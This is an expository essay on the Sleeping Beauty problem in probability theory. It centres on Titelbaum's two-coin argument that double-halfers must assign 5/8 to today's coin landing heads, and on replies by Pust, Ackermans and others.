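# Titelbaum's "An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers" and the Sleeping Beauty Problem

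## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and what do double-halfers believe?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory about how confident a person should be that a coin lands heads when she has lost track of what day it is. Adam Elga brought it to the attention of philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), and they have argued about it ever since. Nearly all answer either 1/2 or 1/3. In *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012), Michael Titelbaum argues against one group of those who answer 1/2. His argument works best if the events in the story happen in a particular order.

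Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday night. The experimenters wake her on Monday morning without telling her the day. On Monday afternoon they tell her it is Monday, put her back to sleep, and then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memories of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday, in a state she cannot tell apart from Monday morning's. Beauty knows all of this before she first falls asleep. When she wakes and does not know the day, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

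The experimenters could also toss the coin on Sunday and then wake her once or twice. Elga argued that the order should make no difference to Beauty's answer, and his main opponent, David Lewis, agreed. But the late toss makes it easier to see why any answer other than 1/2 seems strange once Beauty knows that it is Monday, because she is then thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

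### Credence, evidence and chance

A credence is a degree of belief that obeys the axioms of probability. It ranges from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). So someone whose credence that a die lands six is 1/6 must have credence 5/6 that it does not.

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. When a person learns E, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E, which is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. If she learns that a fair die landed on an even number, her credence in six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is 1/6 divided by 1/2.

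Philosophers use the term self-locating, or centred, propositions for claims about who one is or what time it is, such as "Today is Monday", rather than about what the world is like. Christopher Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, illustrates them with two sages, Zorn and Xingu, who are exactly alike and live on exactly similar planets. Both know every fact about their world, but neither can work out which sage he is. Similarly, if Beauty learns that the coin lands tails, she knows how the whole experiment goes but not whether today is Monday or Tuesday.

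Conditionalization has trouble with self-locating beliefs even outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone watching a reliable clock at 6:00 has credence 0 that it is 6:01, and a minute later her credence is 1. Conditionalizing can never raise a credence of 0, so the rule needs some change to handle these beliefs. Meacham takes this point from Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Hitchcock and builds his own account on it.

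The Principal Principle, which Lewis formulated in 1980, connects credence with objective chance. If a person knows that the chance of an outcome is 1/2, her credence in it should be 1/2, provided that she has no inadmissible evidence. Briggs (2009) explains in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that evidence is admissible when it affects her credence in the outcome only by affecting her credence about the chance. If she sees in a working crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails, that evidence is inadmissible, because it lowers her credence in heads even though she still knows that the chance of heads is 1/2. Lewis had oracles and time travel in mind when he wrote the proviso. People disagree about Sleeping Beauty partly because they disagree about whether "today is Monday" can also be inadmissible.

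### The three answers

Joel Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, sets out the main positions by Beauty's credence in heads at three moments.

| Beauty's credence in heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double-halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday night | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking, day unknown | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After she learns that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Elga is a thirder. When Beauty wakes, she might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Suppose she learned that the coin lands tails. Her two tails awakenings feel the same, so she should give them equal credence. Now suppose she learned instead that it is Monday. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. That makes heads and Monday as likely as tails and Monday. All three situations therefore get the same credence,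 1/3, and because the coin lands heads in only one of them, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

There is also a simpler argument for 1/3, based on counting awakenings. If the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 50 of those awakenings are in runs where the coin lands heads. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey of the debate, the mathematician Peter Winkler judges that thirders have become the dominant camp. But thirders have to explain why Beauty's credence in heads should drop from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday when she already knew that she would wake up. Elga conceded that she learns nothing new about the world but held that her credence should change anyway. Some later thirders reply that being awake now is itself information.

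In a 2001 reply to Elga, Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because waking tells her nothing relevant to the coin. She splits the other half evenly between the two tails awakenings, giving each 1/4. Lewis also kept conditionalization, so when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out "tails and Tuesday" and is left with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. Dividing 1/2 by the total of 3/4 gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Lewis accepted this result. In his view, the news that it is Monday is evidence about the future, namely that Beauty is not in it yet, and such evidence is inadmissible.

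This is hard to accept, and larger numbers make it harder. Nick Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, imagines a Beauty who wakes on a million extra days if the coin lands tails. By Lewis's reasoning, once she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1,000,001/1,000,002. In another of Bostrom's cases, the experimenters will toss the coin ten times and wake Beauty on a vast number of further days unless all ten tosses land heads. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand. Yet a Lewisian halfer who knows that this is her first awakening should be more than 99 percent confident that all ten will land heads, and should be willing to stake $100,000 to win $1,000 on it. Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to take the bet, and it is difficult to disagree.

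Lewis's view still has defenders. Wolfgang Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, derives it from the rule that Beauty should change her beliefs in whatever way has the best expected accuracy, averaging over her two awakenings if the coin lands tails. Lennart Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies with a version of the problem in which Beauty dreams before the experimenters wake her. Ackermans uses principles that Lewisian halfers accept to argue that waking should lower her credence in heads to below 1/2.

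Double-halfers agree with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and with Elga that it should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. If the reason for being a halfer is that nothing Beauty learns during the experiment should move her away from 1/2, then Lewis's increase to 2/3 at that point seems inconsistent. According to Pust, this is how Titelbaum understands the double-halfers' motives.

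The trouble is that the two halves do not fit together under conditionalization. On waking, the double-halfer's credences are typically the same as Lewis's:

- heads and Monday: 1/2
- tails and Monday: 1/4
- tails and Tuesday: 1/4

Conditionalizing on "it is Monday" gives 2/3 for heads, by the same arithmetic as before. The result is still above 1/2 if Beauty splits the tails half unevenly between Monday and Tuesday, as long as she gives Tuesday some credence. This is because she wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, so her credence in heads given Monday is 1/2 divided by her credence that it is Monday. A halfer could avoid this result by making Beauty certain on waking that it is Monday, but the usual double-halfer does not want that. Otherwise, each view has to give something up. Thirders give up 1/2 on waking, Lewis gives up 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday, and double-halfers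 give up ordinary conditionalization.

### How double-halfers defend the missing update

Bostrom denies that he gives up anything. His position, which he calls a hybrid model, treats Beauty as a series of "agent-parts", stretches of her life each with a particular state of knowledge. Before anyone tells her the day, she could be one of three agent-parts: the Monday one if the coin lands heads, or the Monday or Tuesday one if it lands tails. Once she is told that it is Monday, she is a different agent-part, one who knows that it is Monday.

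So she has learned "I am one of the two agent-parts who know that it is Monday", not "I am one of the two Monday agent-parts who do not know the day", which is now false of her. Before the announcement, she gave the first claim credence 0, since she knew that she did not know the day. A credence conditional on something with credence 0 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Her earlier credences therefore do not fix 2/3, or any other value, as her new credence. Bostrom concludes that she can settle on 1/2 without breaking the rule.

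This move is clever, but it would suspend conditionalization everywhere, because anyone who learns anything changes from an agent-part who lacks the information into one who has it. Bostrom answers that the change in self-locating information is irrelevant in ordinary cases and can safely be ignored, but that it matters in Sleeping Beauty. He thinks it matters there mostly because of the ten-toss bet. The hybrid model permits a credence of 1/2 on Monday afternoon, and the bet is his reason for adopting it.

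Bostrom's model provides a good answer to the thirders' counting argument. Suppose that Beauty goes through the experiment twice, in successive weeks, and cannot tell which week it is. She assigns credence 1/4 to each of the four possible pairs of tosses and divides each quarter evenly among the awakenings in that pair. With two heads, both of her awakenings are in a heads week. With one head and one tail, one awakening in three is, and with two tails, none are. Her credence that the coin lands heads in her current week is therefore 1/4 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0), or 5/12. With more repetitions, her credence approaches 1/3, as the counting argument requires. Bostrom keeps 1/2 for the single run because either all of Beauty's actual awakenings in that run are heads awakenings or none are, so the proportion cannot be a third.

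Meacham replaces the rule outright. He thinks a change in purely self-locating belief, one that rules no possible world in or out, shouldn't affect beliefs about the world. Under his version, compartmentalized conditionalization, Beauty first rescales her credences in the possible worlds her evidence leaves open so that they add up to 1. She then divides each world's credence among the places and times where she might be in that world.

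When Beauty wakes up, the tails world gains a second possible location, Tuesday, but no world disappears, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. When she learns that it is Monday, the tails world loses Tuesday and its whole 1/2 goes to "tails and Monday", so her credence in heads is still 1/2. Meacham compares this to water in a tank with inner walls, where squeezing one cell raises the water level only in that cell. He credits essentially the same account to the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle, who proposed it in 1993.

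Meacham's case against Elga and Lewis rests on a story about brains in vats. Scientists toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, then every day at noon they create a batch of brains whose experiences are just like yours, and every midnight they destroy half that number. If it lands heads, they do nothing. On Elga's approach, your credence in tails rises towards 1 as the duplicates accumulate. On Lewis's approach, creating duplicates changes nothing but destroying them counts against tails, so your credence in heads rises towards 1. Meacham thinks your credence in heads should stay at 1/2 throughout. His argument assumes that duplicates of a person should be treated like repeated awakenings of one person, which a thirder or a Lewisian could deny.

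The first of Meacham's two steps is called the "Halfer Rule", a term that Vincent Conitzer takes from Briggs in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). As Conitzer defines it, the rule is to set the probabilities of the possible worlds that the evidence excludes to zero, then rescale the rest so that they keep their ratios and add up to 1. The number of awakenings in a world does not affect the result. Neither "I am awake" nor "it is Monday" excludes heads or tails, so the credence in heads stays the same. The rule alone does not specify how to divide the credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday.

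The Halfer Rule also has a troubling consequence, which Conitzer shows with an example. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday whatever happens. She sees how one fair coin landed on Monday and how another landed on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, that excludes only the possibility that both coins landed tails. The Halfer Rule then gives 1/3 to each of the other three possibilities, so her credence that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It would also fall to 1/3 if she saw tails. She could therefore have predicted the drop on Sunday, and it is hard to see what she learned to justify it.

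Meacham had already noticed a similar result. In his version, if the coin lands tails, the experimenters use a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday. If it lands heads, they pick the colour of the single room at random. Whichever colour Beauty sees, her credence in heads drops to 1/3. Meacham considered this tolerable and argued that the sceptical conclusions from such cases affect only people in outlandish situations, though Conitzer's coin example is not very outlandish by the standards of this literature.

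### Who is a double-halfer?

Bostrom and Meacham are clearly double-halfers. Pust's position is less clear. He defends double-halfers against Titelbaum, but he argues only that the objection gives them no special reason to be embarrassed, without saying that they are right. Winkler calls Pust a halfer but doesn't say which kind.

Pust lists Briggs's 2010 paper, *Putting a Value on Beauty*, as a double-halfer's work, while Schwarz cites it among the arguments for thirding. Schwarz is closer to the truth. In the thesis chapter of the same title, Briggs concludes that the right answer depends on which theory of rational choice is right. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, should favour the approach that goes with thirding. Evidential decision theorists, who also count what an act indicates, such as what Beauty probably does at her other awakening, should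 favour the approach that goes with halfing. Winkler reports that Briggs is a causal decision theorist, which would make Briggs, who named the halfers' rule, a thirder.

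## How does a second coin toss push the credence above 1/2?

Titelbaum adds a second coin toss to the original experiment and changes nothing else. The Monday toss still decides whether Beauty wakes on Tuesday. On Tuesday the experimenters toss a fair coin again, whether or not Beauty is awake, and the result doesn't affect what happens to her. Beauty knows all this in advance.

She wakes up not knowing what day it is. The original question was how confident she should be that the Monday coin lands heads. Titelbaum instead asks how confident she should be that today's coin lands heads.

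"Today's coin" is the Monday coin if today is Monday and the Tuesday coin if today is Tuesday. Beauty can't tell which coin it is, but she knows that it is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. So 1/2 looks like the only sensible credence that it will land heads, but halfers of the usual kind cannot assign it.

### The derivation

Today's coin lands heads in exactly two cases: it is Monday and the Monday coin lands heads, or it is Tuesday and the Tuesday coin lands heads. These cannot both be true, so Beauty's credence that today's coin lands heads is the sum of her credences in the two cases.

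A halfer's credence that the Monday coin lands heads is 1/2. If it does land heads, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday, so if she is awake, it must be Monday. The halfer's credence that it is Monday and the Monday coin lands heads is therefore also 1/2.

That leaves 1/2 for the Monday coin landing tails. If Beauty divides this equally between the two days, her credence that it is Tuesday is 1/4. The Tuesday coin is fair, so her credence that it is Tuesday and the Tuesday coin lands heads is half of that, or 1/8. Adding the 1/2 for the Monday coin landing heads gives 5/8.

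| Beauty's situation on waking | Today's coin | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, and the Monday coin lands heads | heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, and the Monday coin lands tails | tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, and the Tuesday coin lands heads | heads | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Tuesday, and the Tuesday coin lands tails | tails | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Credence that today's coin lands heads | | 5/8 | 1/2 |

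The thirder adds 1/3 and 1/6 and gets 1/2, as one would hope.

The halfer's credence that today's coin lands heads exceeds 1/2 because the Monday coin affects which coin is today's. If the Monday coin lands heads, then today's coin is the Monday coin, so it lands heads. If the Monday coin lands tails, today might still be Tuesday, and the Tuesday coin could land heads. The first case contributes 1/2 to the halfer's credence, and the second adds to it.

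Counting awakenings supports the thirder. In 400 runs of the experiment, Beauty wakes about 600 times: 400 times on a Monday and 200 times on a Tuesday. That day's coin lands heads on about 200 of the Mondays and 100 of the Tuesdays, which is half of all her awakenings. The halfer's 5/8 is instead the average, over runs, of the share of awakenings in each run at which the day's coin lands heads. That share is 1 in about 200 runs, 1/2 in about 100, and 0 in the rest.

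Builes defends averaging in this way in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, measuring inaccuracy by the squared distance between a credence and the truth. Beauty should be a thirder about the Monday coin if she wants to minimize her expected total inaccuracy over all her awakenings, and a halfer if she wants to minimize her expected average inaccuracy. For today's coin, minimizing the total gives 1/2 and minimizing the average gives 5/8. Builes argues for averaging on the ground that what a person should believe now does not depend on which other moments belong to her own life. Someone who finds 5/8 absurd may still take it as a reason not to average.

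### What the argument needs

The conclusion that Beauty's credence must be above 1/2 rests on four premises:

1. Her credence that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of her credences in each.
2. On waking, her credence that the Monday coin lands heads is 1/2.
3. If she is awake and the Monday coin lands heads, then it is Monday.
4. She has some credence, however small, that it is Tuesday and the Tuesday coin lands heads.

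The first is an axiom of probability, the second is what makes someone a halfer, and the third follows from the rules of the experiment. The fourth seems hard to deny for someone who has lost track of the day. But it does not follow from the Halfer Rule alone, and Conitzer notes in a footnote that the result depends on how the halfer spreads credence over the days. The equal split between Monday and Tuesday is needed only for the exact figure of 5/8, not to show that the credence exceeds 1/2.

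Titelbaum's derivation does not use conditionalization, because Beauty holds all the credences in it at a single moment, when she has just woken up and nobody has told her anything. Giving up conditionalization therefore does not help double-halfers here. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, likewise observes that Titelbaum needs only the probability axioms once the halfer has granted a credence of 1/2 for the Monday coin.

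The calculation can also be put in a general form that covers every view. Let h be Beauty's credence on waking that the Monday coin lands heads, and let t be her credence that it is Tuesday. Her credence that today's coin lands heads is then

h + t/2.

This equals 1/2 exactly when h = (1 − t)/2, or in other words when

h/(1 − t) = 1/2.

The left-hand side is Beauty's conditional credence in Monday heads given that it is Monday, because 1 − t is her credence that it is Monday, and the Monday coin lands heads only if today is Monday. So she can have credence 1/2 in today's coin landing heads only if that conditional credence is also 1/2. The thirder's is 1/3 divided by 2/3, which is 1/2. The halfer's is 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3.

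This is the same 2/3 that Lewis accepted. The double-halfer refuses to adopt it as her credence when she learns the day, but the proportions of her credences imply it from the moment she wakes. It therefore affects her credence about today's coin before she has learned anything.

With h fixed at 1/2, Beauty's credence that today's coin lands heads is 1/2 + t/2. If she is only 10 percent confident that it is Tuesday, she should be 55 percent confident of heads on today's toss. Her credence reaches its maximum of 3/4 if she is certain that it is Tuesday whenever the Monday coin lands tails. Even if she woke on a million extra days after tails, with an idle toss on each, and divided her credence in tails equally among the days, her credence in heads today would be just under 3/4. This result is milder than Lewis's, which rises almost to certainty in Bostrom's version with a million extra days.

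### Why aim at double-halfers?

Titelbaum calls the 5/8 result "ridiculous" and "embarrassing" in passages that Pust quotes, since Beauty knows that the coin is fair and has no information about how it will land. In another passage, which Ackermans quotes, he imagines the experimenters putting the coin in Beauty's hand. They tell her that they will flip it in ten minutes and that its outcome has no influence on her present condition, and add that "if you like you can be the one to flip it". The halfer thinks she should still be more than 50 percent confident that it will come up heads.

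Lewisian halfers are also committed to 5/8, because their credences on waking are the same as the double-halfer's. But someone who already accepts Lewis's 2/3 will not be much troubled by 5/8.

Double-halfers broke with Lewis to avoid such credences. Titelbaum takes their main motivation to be the idea that "all this sleeping/waking/day-of-the-week stuff" cannot justify a credence other than 1/2 in the flip of a fair coin. To keep this idea, they made the major concession of giving up ordinary conditionalization, but the two-toss case suggests that they still end up with a credence other than 1/2.

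Thirders don't keep every credence at 1/2 either. They give 1/3 to heads on the Monday coin, although they know the coin is fair. Nobody who gives any credence to its being Tuesday can have 1/2 for both coins, because h + t/2 and h cannot both equal 1/2 unless t is zero. In his abstract, Titelbaum draws the wider conclusion that we can no longer deny that self-locating information produces an unexpected kind of inadmissible evidence. Lewis was right about this, even if he was wrong about the 2/3.

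In a footnote that Ackermans reports, Titelbaum claims that double-halfers should be more embarrassed than thirders because only double-halfers need direct inference to motivate their position. Direct inference means setting a credence equal to a known objective probability, as in the Principal Principle. Thirders and Lewisian halfers have other reasons for their views, so they can give up direct inference in some cases.

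Elga's original argument for 1/3 also used a direct inference, in its step about what Beauty should believe once she knows that it is Monday. Thirders have other arguments, such as the one from counting awakenings, so they could give up that step and keep their view. But some double-halfers also have arguments that do not start from the fairness of the coin, such as Meacham's about purely self-locating belief. Ackermans notes that Pust, too, seems to favour a motivation based on how credences should persist over time, and that Titelbaum considers motivations of that sort "decisively undermined". The charge of embarrassment therefore applies most strongly to double-halfers who hold their view because they think a fair coin should always get a credence of 1/2.

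### From 5/8 to 1/2, whatever the day

Another oddity, which does not depend on anyone's motives, arises if the experimenters wait a few minutes after each awakening and then tell Beauty what day it is.

If Beauty learns that it is Monday, today's coin is the Monday coin, and as a double-halfer she gives heads a credence of 1/2. If she learns that it is Tuesday, today's coin is the Tuesday coin. She can infer that the Monday coin landed tails, but this has no bearing on the Tuesday toss, so her credence in heads is again 1/2. Her credence that today's coin lands heads falls from 5/8 to 1/2 whichever day it is, and she can foresee this as soon as she wakes.

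| Credence that today's coin lands heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double-halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking, day unknown | 1/2 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Lewisian's credences are consistent. Her 5/8 is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, weighted by 3/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. Learning which day it is can raise or lower her credence, but it can only lower the double-halfer's. On this point the double-halfer is therefore worse off, although both assign 5/8 beforehand. Conitzer's example with two coins has the same pattern, since Beauty's credence moves from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever day she learns it is. He stresses that she neither sleeps nor loses any memories in between.

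One could try to turn the drop into a sure loss of money by offering Beauty a ticket that pays $100 if today's coin lands heads. At a credence of 5/8, she should be willing to pay up to $62.50 for it. A few minutes later, once she knows the day, she should be willing to sell it for $50. If she trades at these prices, she loses $12.50 at every awakening.

But this only works if she treats each awakening's bet separately. Suppose she expects to make the same choice whenever she wakes. Over many runs, she would then buy an average of 1.5 tickets per run, of which 0.75 would win, so she would pay no more than $50 for each and lose nothing. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out that fair betting odds and credences can differ when a bet takes place twice. The drop in her credence does not depend on how she bets.

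### The sure-thing constraint

In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) defend a principle that forbids such a drop. They do not discuss the two-toss case, but it fits their principle very well. They cite two works by Titelbaum, from 2008 and 2013, but not his paper on double-halfers.

The Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle says that if a person assigns probability r to A hypothetical on C, and also assigns r to A hypothetical on not-C, then she should assign r to A. A "hypothetical" probability is the one she would have if she had that information. The rationale is that either C or not-C must be true, and if she would assign r in both cases, she has no reason to wait until she learns which is true.

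In the two-toss case, let A be "today's coin lands heads" and let C be "it is Monday". The double-halfer would assign 1/2 to A whether she learned that it is Monday or that it is not. By the principle, she should therefore assign 1/2 to A now, but she assigns 5/8.

The original problem contains no such conflict, because learning that it is Tuesday would reduce Beauty's credence in heads to 0. Button and colleagues therefore build a variant in which the experimenters toss a fair coin twice. If the first toss lands tails, Beauty wakes on both days. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, on Monday if the second toss lands heads and on Tuesday if the second toss lands tails. They argue that a halfer must still give 1/2 to heads on the first toss, since changing the day of a single awakening should make no difference.

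Suppose Beauty then learns that it is Monday. This rules out heads followed by tails, which had a probability of 1/4 on Sunday. The remaining possibilities are tails on the first toss, with a probability of 1/2, and two heads, with a probability of 1/4, so her credence that the first toss landed heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday. By the Sure-Thing Principle, her credence should be 1/3 before she learns the day.

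Button and colleagues intend this to refute every halfer, but it works better against double-halfers who follow Meacham's rule than against Lewisian halfers. When a Lewisian halfer wakes in this variant, she gives 1/4 to each combination of day and first toss. If she conditionalizes on its being Monday, two equal possibilities remain and her credence stays at 1/2. She can therefore keep the Sure-Thing Principle and dispute the 1/3. The double-halfer cannot do this, because Meacham's rule takes her from 1/2 to 1/3 on either day.

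She can distinguish two quantities that are usually equal. The first is her current credence that it is Monday and today's coin lands heads, divided by her current credence that it is Monday. The second is the credence she will have that today's coin lands heads once she learns that it is Monday. In the two-toss case, the first is 2/3 and the second is 1/2.

If "hypothetical" probabilities are ratios, the Sure-Thing Principle is an elementary theorem, and the double-halfer obeys it. Her ratio is 2/3 for Monday and 1/2 for Tuesday. Because these differ, the theorem does not require her credence to be 1/2, and her credence of 5/8 is their correct weighted average. Her credences are coherent at every moment. She violates the principle only if it concerns the credences she would have after learning the day.

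The Halfer Rule, as Builes states it, makes the difference between the two explicit because it starts from Beauty's prior credences and doesn't use the proportions she had on waking, including the earlier ratio of 2/3. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence that the Monday coin lands heads stays at 1/2. She now knows that today's coin is the Monday coin, so her credence that today's coin lands heads is also 1/2.

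Button and colleagues note that some halfers take this way out, denying that probabilities hypothetical on self-locating claims are conditional probabilities. They reply that the principle should hold however one understands the hypothetical probabilities. This seems right as far as it goes. The distinction explains how the double-halfer can move from 5/8 to 1/2 without contradicting herself, but not why her credence should be 5/8 in the first place, when she knows that any answer to "What day is it?" will bring it to 1/2.

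She might reply that thirders are in the same position, since they know on Sunday that their credence will move from 1/2 to 1/3 when they wake. That move conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that someone who is certain of her future credence should adopt it now. But Reflection compares credences at different times, while the Sure-Thing Principle compares a person's actual credence with the ones she would have given further information. Button and colleagues reject Reflection and keep their Sure-Thing Principle. The two principles conflict in their variant, where Reflection gives 1/2 and the Sure-Thing Principle gives 1/3.

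Their second argument uses large numbers instead of the principle. They change the variant so that Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens. On the day when she would have slept, the experimenters tell her that the first toss landed heads. They argue that this change makes no difference to what she should believe on the days when she hears nothing. They then apply the same setup to 40,000 numbered coins, and each day a screen shows Beauty the numbers of the coins she would have been told about. About 10,000 numbers appear. About a third of the other 30,000 or so coins landed heads on their first toss. If the experimenters pick a coin at random and its number is not on the screen, Beauty should be about 1/3 confident that its first toss landed heads.

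A follower of Meacham's rule agrees about the 40,000 coins but still says 1/2 when there is only one. The other coins are unconnected to the one she is asking about, so it is odd that they matter. With two coins, the rule gives 3/7 for heads on the first coin if neither number appears on the screen, and 1/3 if only the second coin's number appears. Button and colleagues find it absurd that two equally irrelevant pieces of news should have different effects.

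## Does the coin's fairness settle what Beauty should believe about it?

Titelbaum's objection relies on the idea that Beauty's credence that today's coin lands heads should be 1/2 because she knows the coin is fair. Pust agrees that double-halfers must have a credence above 1/2, but he denies that the coin's fairness settles the question. Beauty also knows the chances of the different ways the whole experiment can go, and Pust argues that those chances support 5/8 just as well as the coin's fairness supports 1/2.

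A double-halfer could respond that claims about "today" have no objective chances for credences to match. Pust thinks this is too quick. He doubts that "today is Monday" has a chance, but argues that someone who has lost track of time can still hold a fair coin and be 1/2 confident that its next toss will land heads.

### When two chances conflict

Pust's principle of direct inference is a simplified relative of Lewis's Principal Principle. Suppose a person knows that a particular thing is of kind R, and that anything of kind R has chance n of turning out to be T. Under the principle, her credence that this thing turns out to be T should be n, provided the rest of her evidence is admissible.

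The trouble is that everything belongs to many kinds at once, and their chances can differ. Pust takes two rules for such conflicts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach:

- If one description is logically stronger, meaning that whatever fits it must also fit the other, use the chance that goes with the stronger description.
- If neither description is logically stronger and the chances differ, direct inference supports no credence at all.

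Suppose that 10 percent of a town's drivers have an accident in a given year, but 20 percent of its drivers under 25 do. For a 22-year-old driver, we should use the 20 percent figure, because drivers under 25 are a narrower group within the town's drivers. Now suppose that she drives a small car, that the rate for small cars is 5 percent, and that nobody has a figure for young drivers of small cars. Neither the under-25 group nor the small-car group contains the other, so neither rate determines how confident we should be that she will have an accident. There may be other grounds for choosing a number, but direct inference from these rates doesn't supply one.

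### The coin and the experiment

Pust takes Titelbaum to argue from the coin's fairness. Today's toss is a fair toss on a day when Beauty is awake. Such a toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so if the rest of her evidence is admissible, her credence that it lands heads should be 1/2.

Pust counters it with an argument based on the experiment. Beauty knows she is in a two-toss experiment, which can go in three ways. In the table, a "waking-day toss" is a toss on a day when she is awake.

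| How the experiment goes | Chance | Credence in heads today, if it goes this way |
|---|---|---|
| One waking-day toss, which lands heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two waking-day tosses, one heads and one tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No waking-day toss lands heads | 1/4 | 0 |

Direct inference sets Beauty's credences equal to the chances in the middle column. Weighting the last column by these credences gives 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8. The 1/2 in the last column comes from treating the two awakenings as equally likely, not from a chance, but any figure above zero would make the total greater than 1/2.

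Scaling the earlier count of awakenings up to 800 runs shows where the two figures come from, though this illustration is neither Pust's nor Ackermans's. In 400 runs, there is one waking-day toss, and it lands heads. In another 200, one toss lands heads and one lands tails, and in the remaining 200, both land tails. Heads comes up in 600 of the 1,200 waking-day tosses, or half, but the average share of heads per run is 5/8.

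Someone who picks one of the 1,200 tosses at random should be 1/2 confident that it landed heads. Someone who picks one of the 800 runs at random, and then one of its waking-day tosses, should be 5/8 confident. Nobody picked today's toss for Beauty in either way, so she cannot work out from the count alone which figure to use.

Pust argues that Reichenbach's rules do not settle what Beauty should believe either. The argument from the coin relies on a property of a pair, a toss and the experiment it belongs to, while the argument from the experiment relies on a property of the experiment alone. In his view, a property of pairs cannot be logically stronger or weaker than a property of single things. The rules therefore favor neither argument, and direct inference supports no credence that today's toss lands heads. The thirder's 1/2 is then no better supported than the double-halfer's 5/8, and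 Pust sees no reason why only the double-halfer should be embarrassed.

He does not extend this defense to Lewis. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday in the original experiment, Lewis's view gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads on the only toss. No defensible assignment of chances gives that toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads, so there is no rival to the chance of 1/2 that follows from the coin's fairness. A double-halfer can therefore consistently reject Lewis's 2/3 and accept 5/8 in the two-toss case.

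The same reasoning fits her return to 1/2 when she learns the day. If she learns that it is Monday, today's coin lands heads only if the experiment has a single waking-day toss, which has a chance of 1/2, and the two arguments then give the same answer. This makes her pattern of credences less arbitrary than it first looks, but it gives her no positive reason for 5/8, and Pust does not claim to have one.

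### Can a description of a pair be stronger?

Pust's case depends on his refusal to compare pairs with single things, and that refusal was already in dispute. In 2008 a group around the philosopher John Pollock used direct inference to argue for 1/3 in the original problem. Pust objected in 2011 that an equally good inference gives 1/2, and Thorn, Draper and Horgan have since debated his objection.

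Thorn (2011), in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity*, offers a counterexample. A cinema shows two films on one day, a comedy and a documentary. Ninety people see the comedy and ten see the documentary. Pat saw one of the films, and we know nothing else that bears on which. One of the two films is a documentary, which suggests a probability of 1/2 that Pat saw it, but only ten of the hundred people did, so the probability is plainly 1/10. The 1/2 is based on a description of a film, and the 1/10 on a description of a film together with someone who saw it. By Pust's standard, neither figure should take precedence over the other.

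Thorn concludes that a description of a pair can be stronger than a description of one of its members. Horgan's *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) defends a definition of "logically stronger" that allows this. Pust mentions both replies in a footnote to his 2023 paper but does not discuss the cinema.

In the two-toss case, Thorn's standard favours the thirder. "A waking-day toss in a two-toss experiment" is stronger than "a two-toss experiment", so Beauty should count tosses even when she asks what kind of run she is in. Of the 1,200 waking-day tosses, 400 belong to each of the three kinds of run, so her credence in each kind is 1/3, instead of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The argument from the experiment then gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which removes the conflict.

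A halfer can reply that Pat was one of a hundred people who really went to the cinema, while Beauty goes through the experiment once and the 1,200 tosses are imaginary. The chance that her run has a single waking-day toss is 1/2, whatever the proportions over many runs. Thorn's example seems to show that Pust's ban on comparing pairs with single things is too strict, but it is less clear that Beauty should think of today's toss as a random member of a large collection.

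### Ackermans's answer

Ackermans posted his reply to Pust in December 2024 and revised it in April 2025. It is a preprint, and Pust does not appear to have answered it in print.

Ackermans first points out that a stalemate over direct inference would hurt double-halfers more than thirders, because Pust's paper contains no objection to Titelbaum's claim that only double-halfers need direct inference. Thirders can instead derive their credence of 1/2 that today's coin lands heads from their credence of 1/3 that the Monday coin lands heads.

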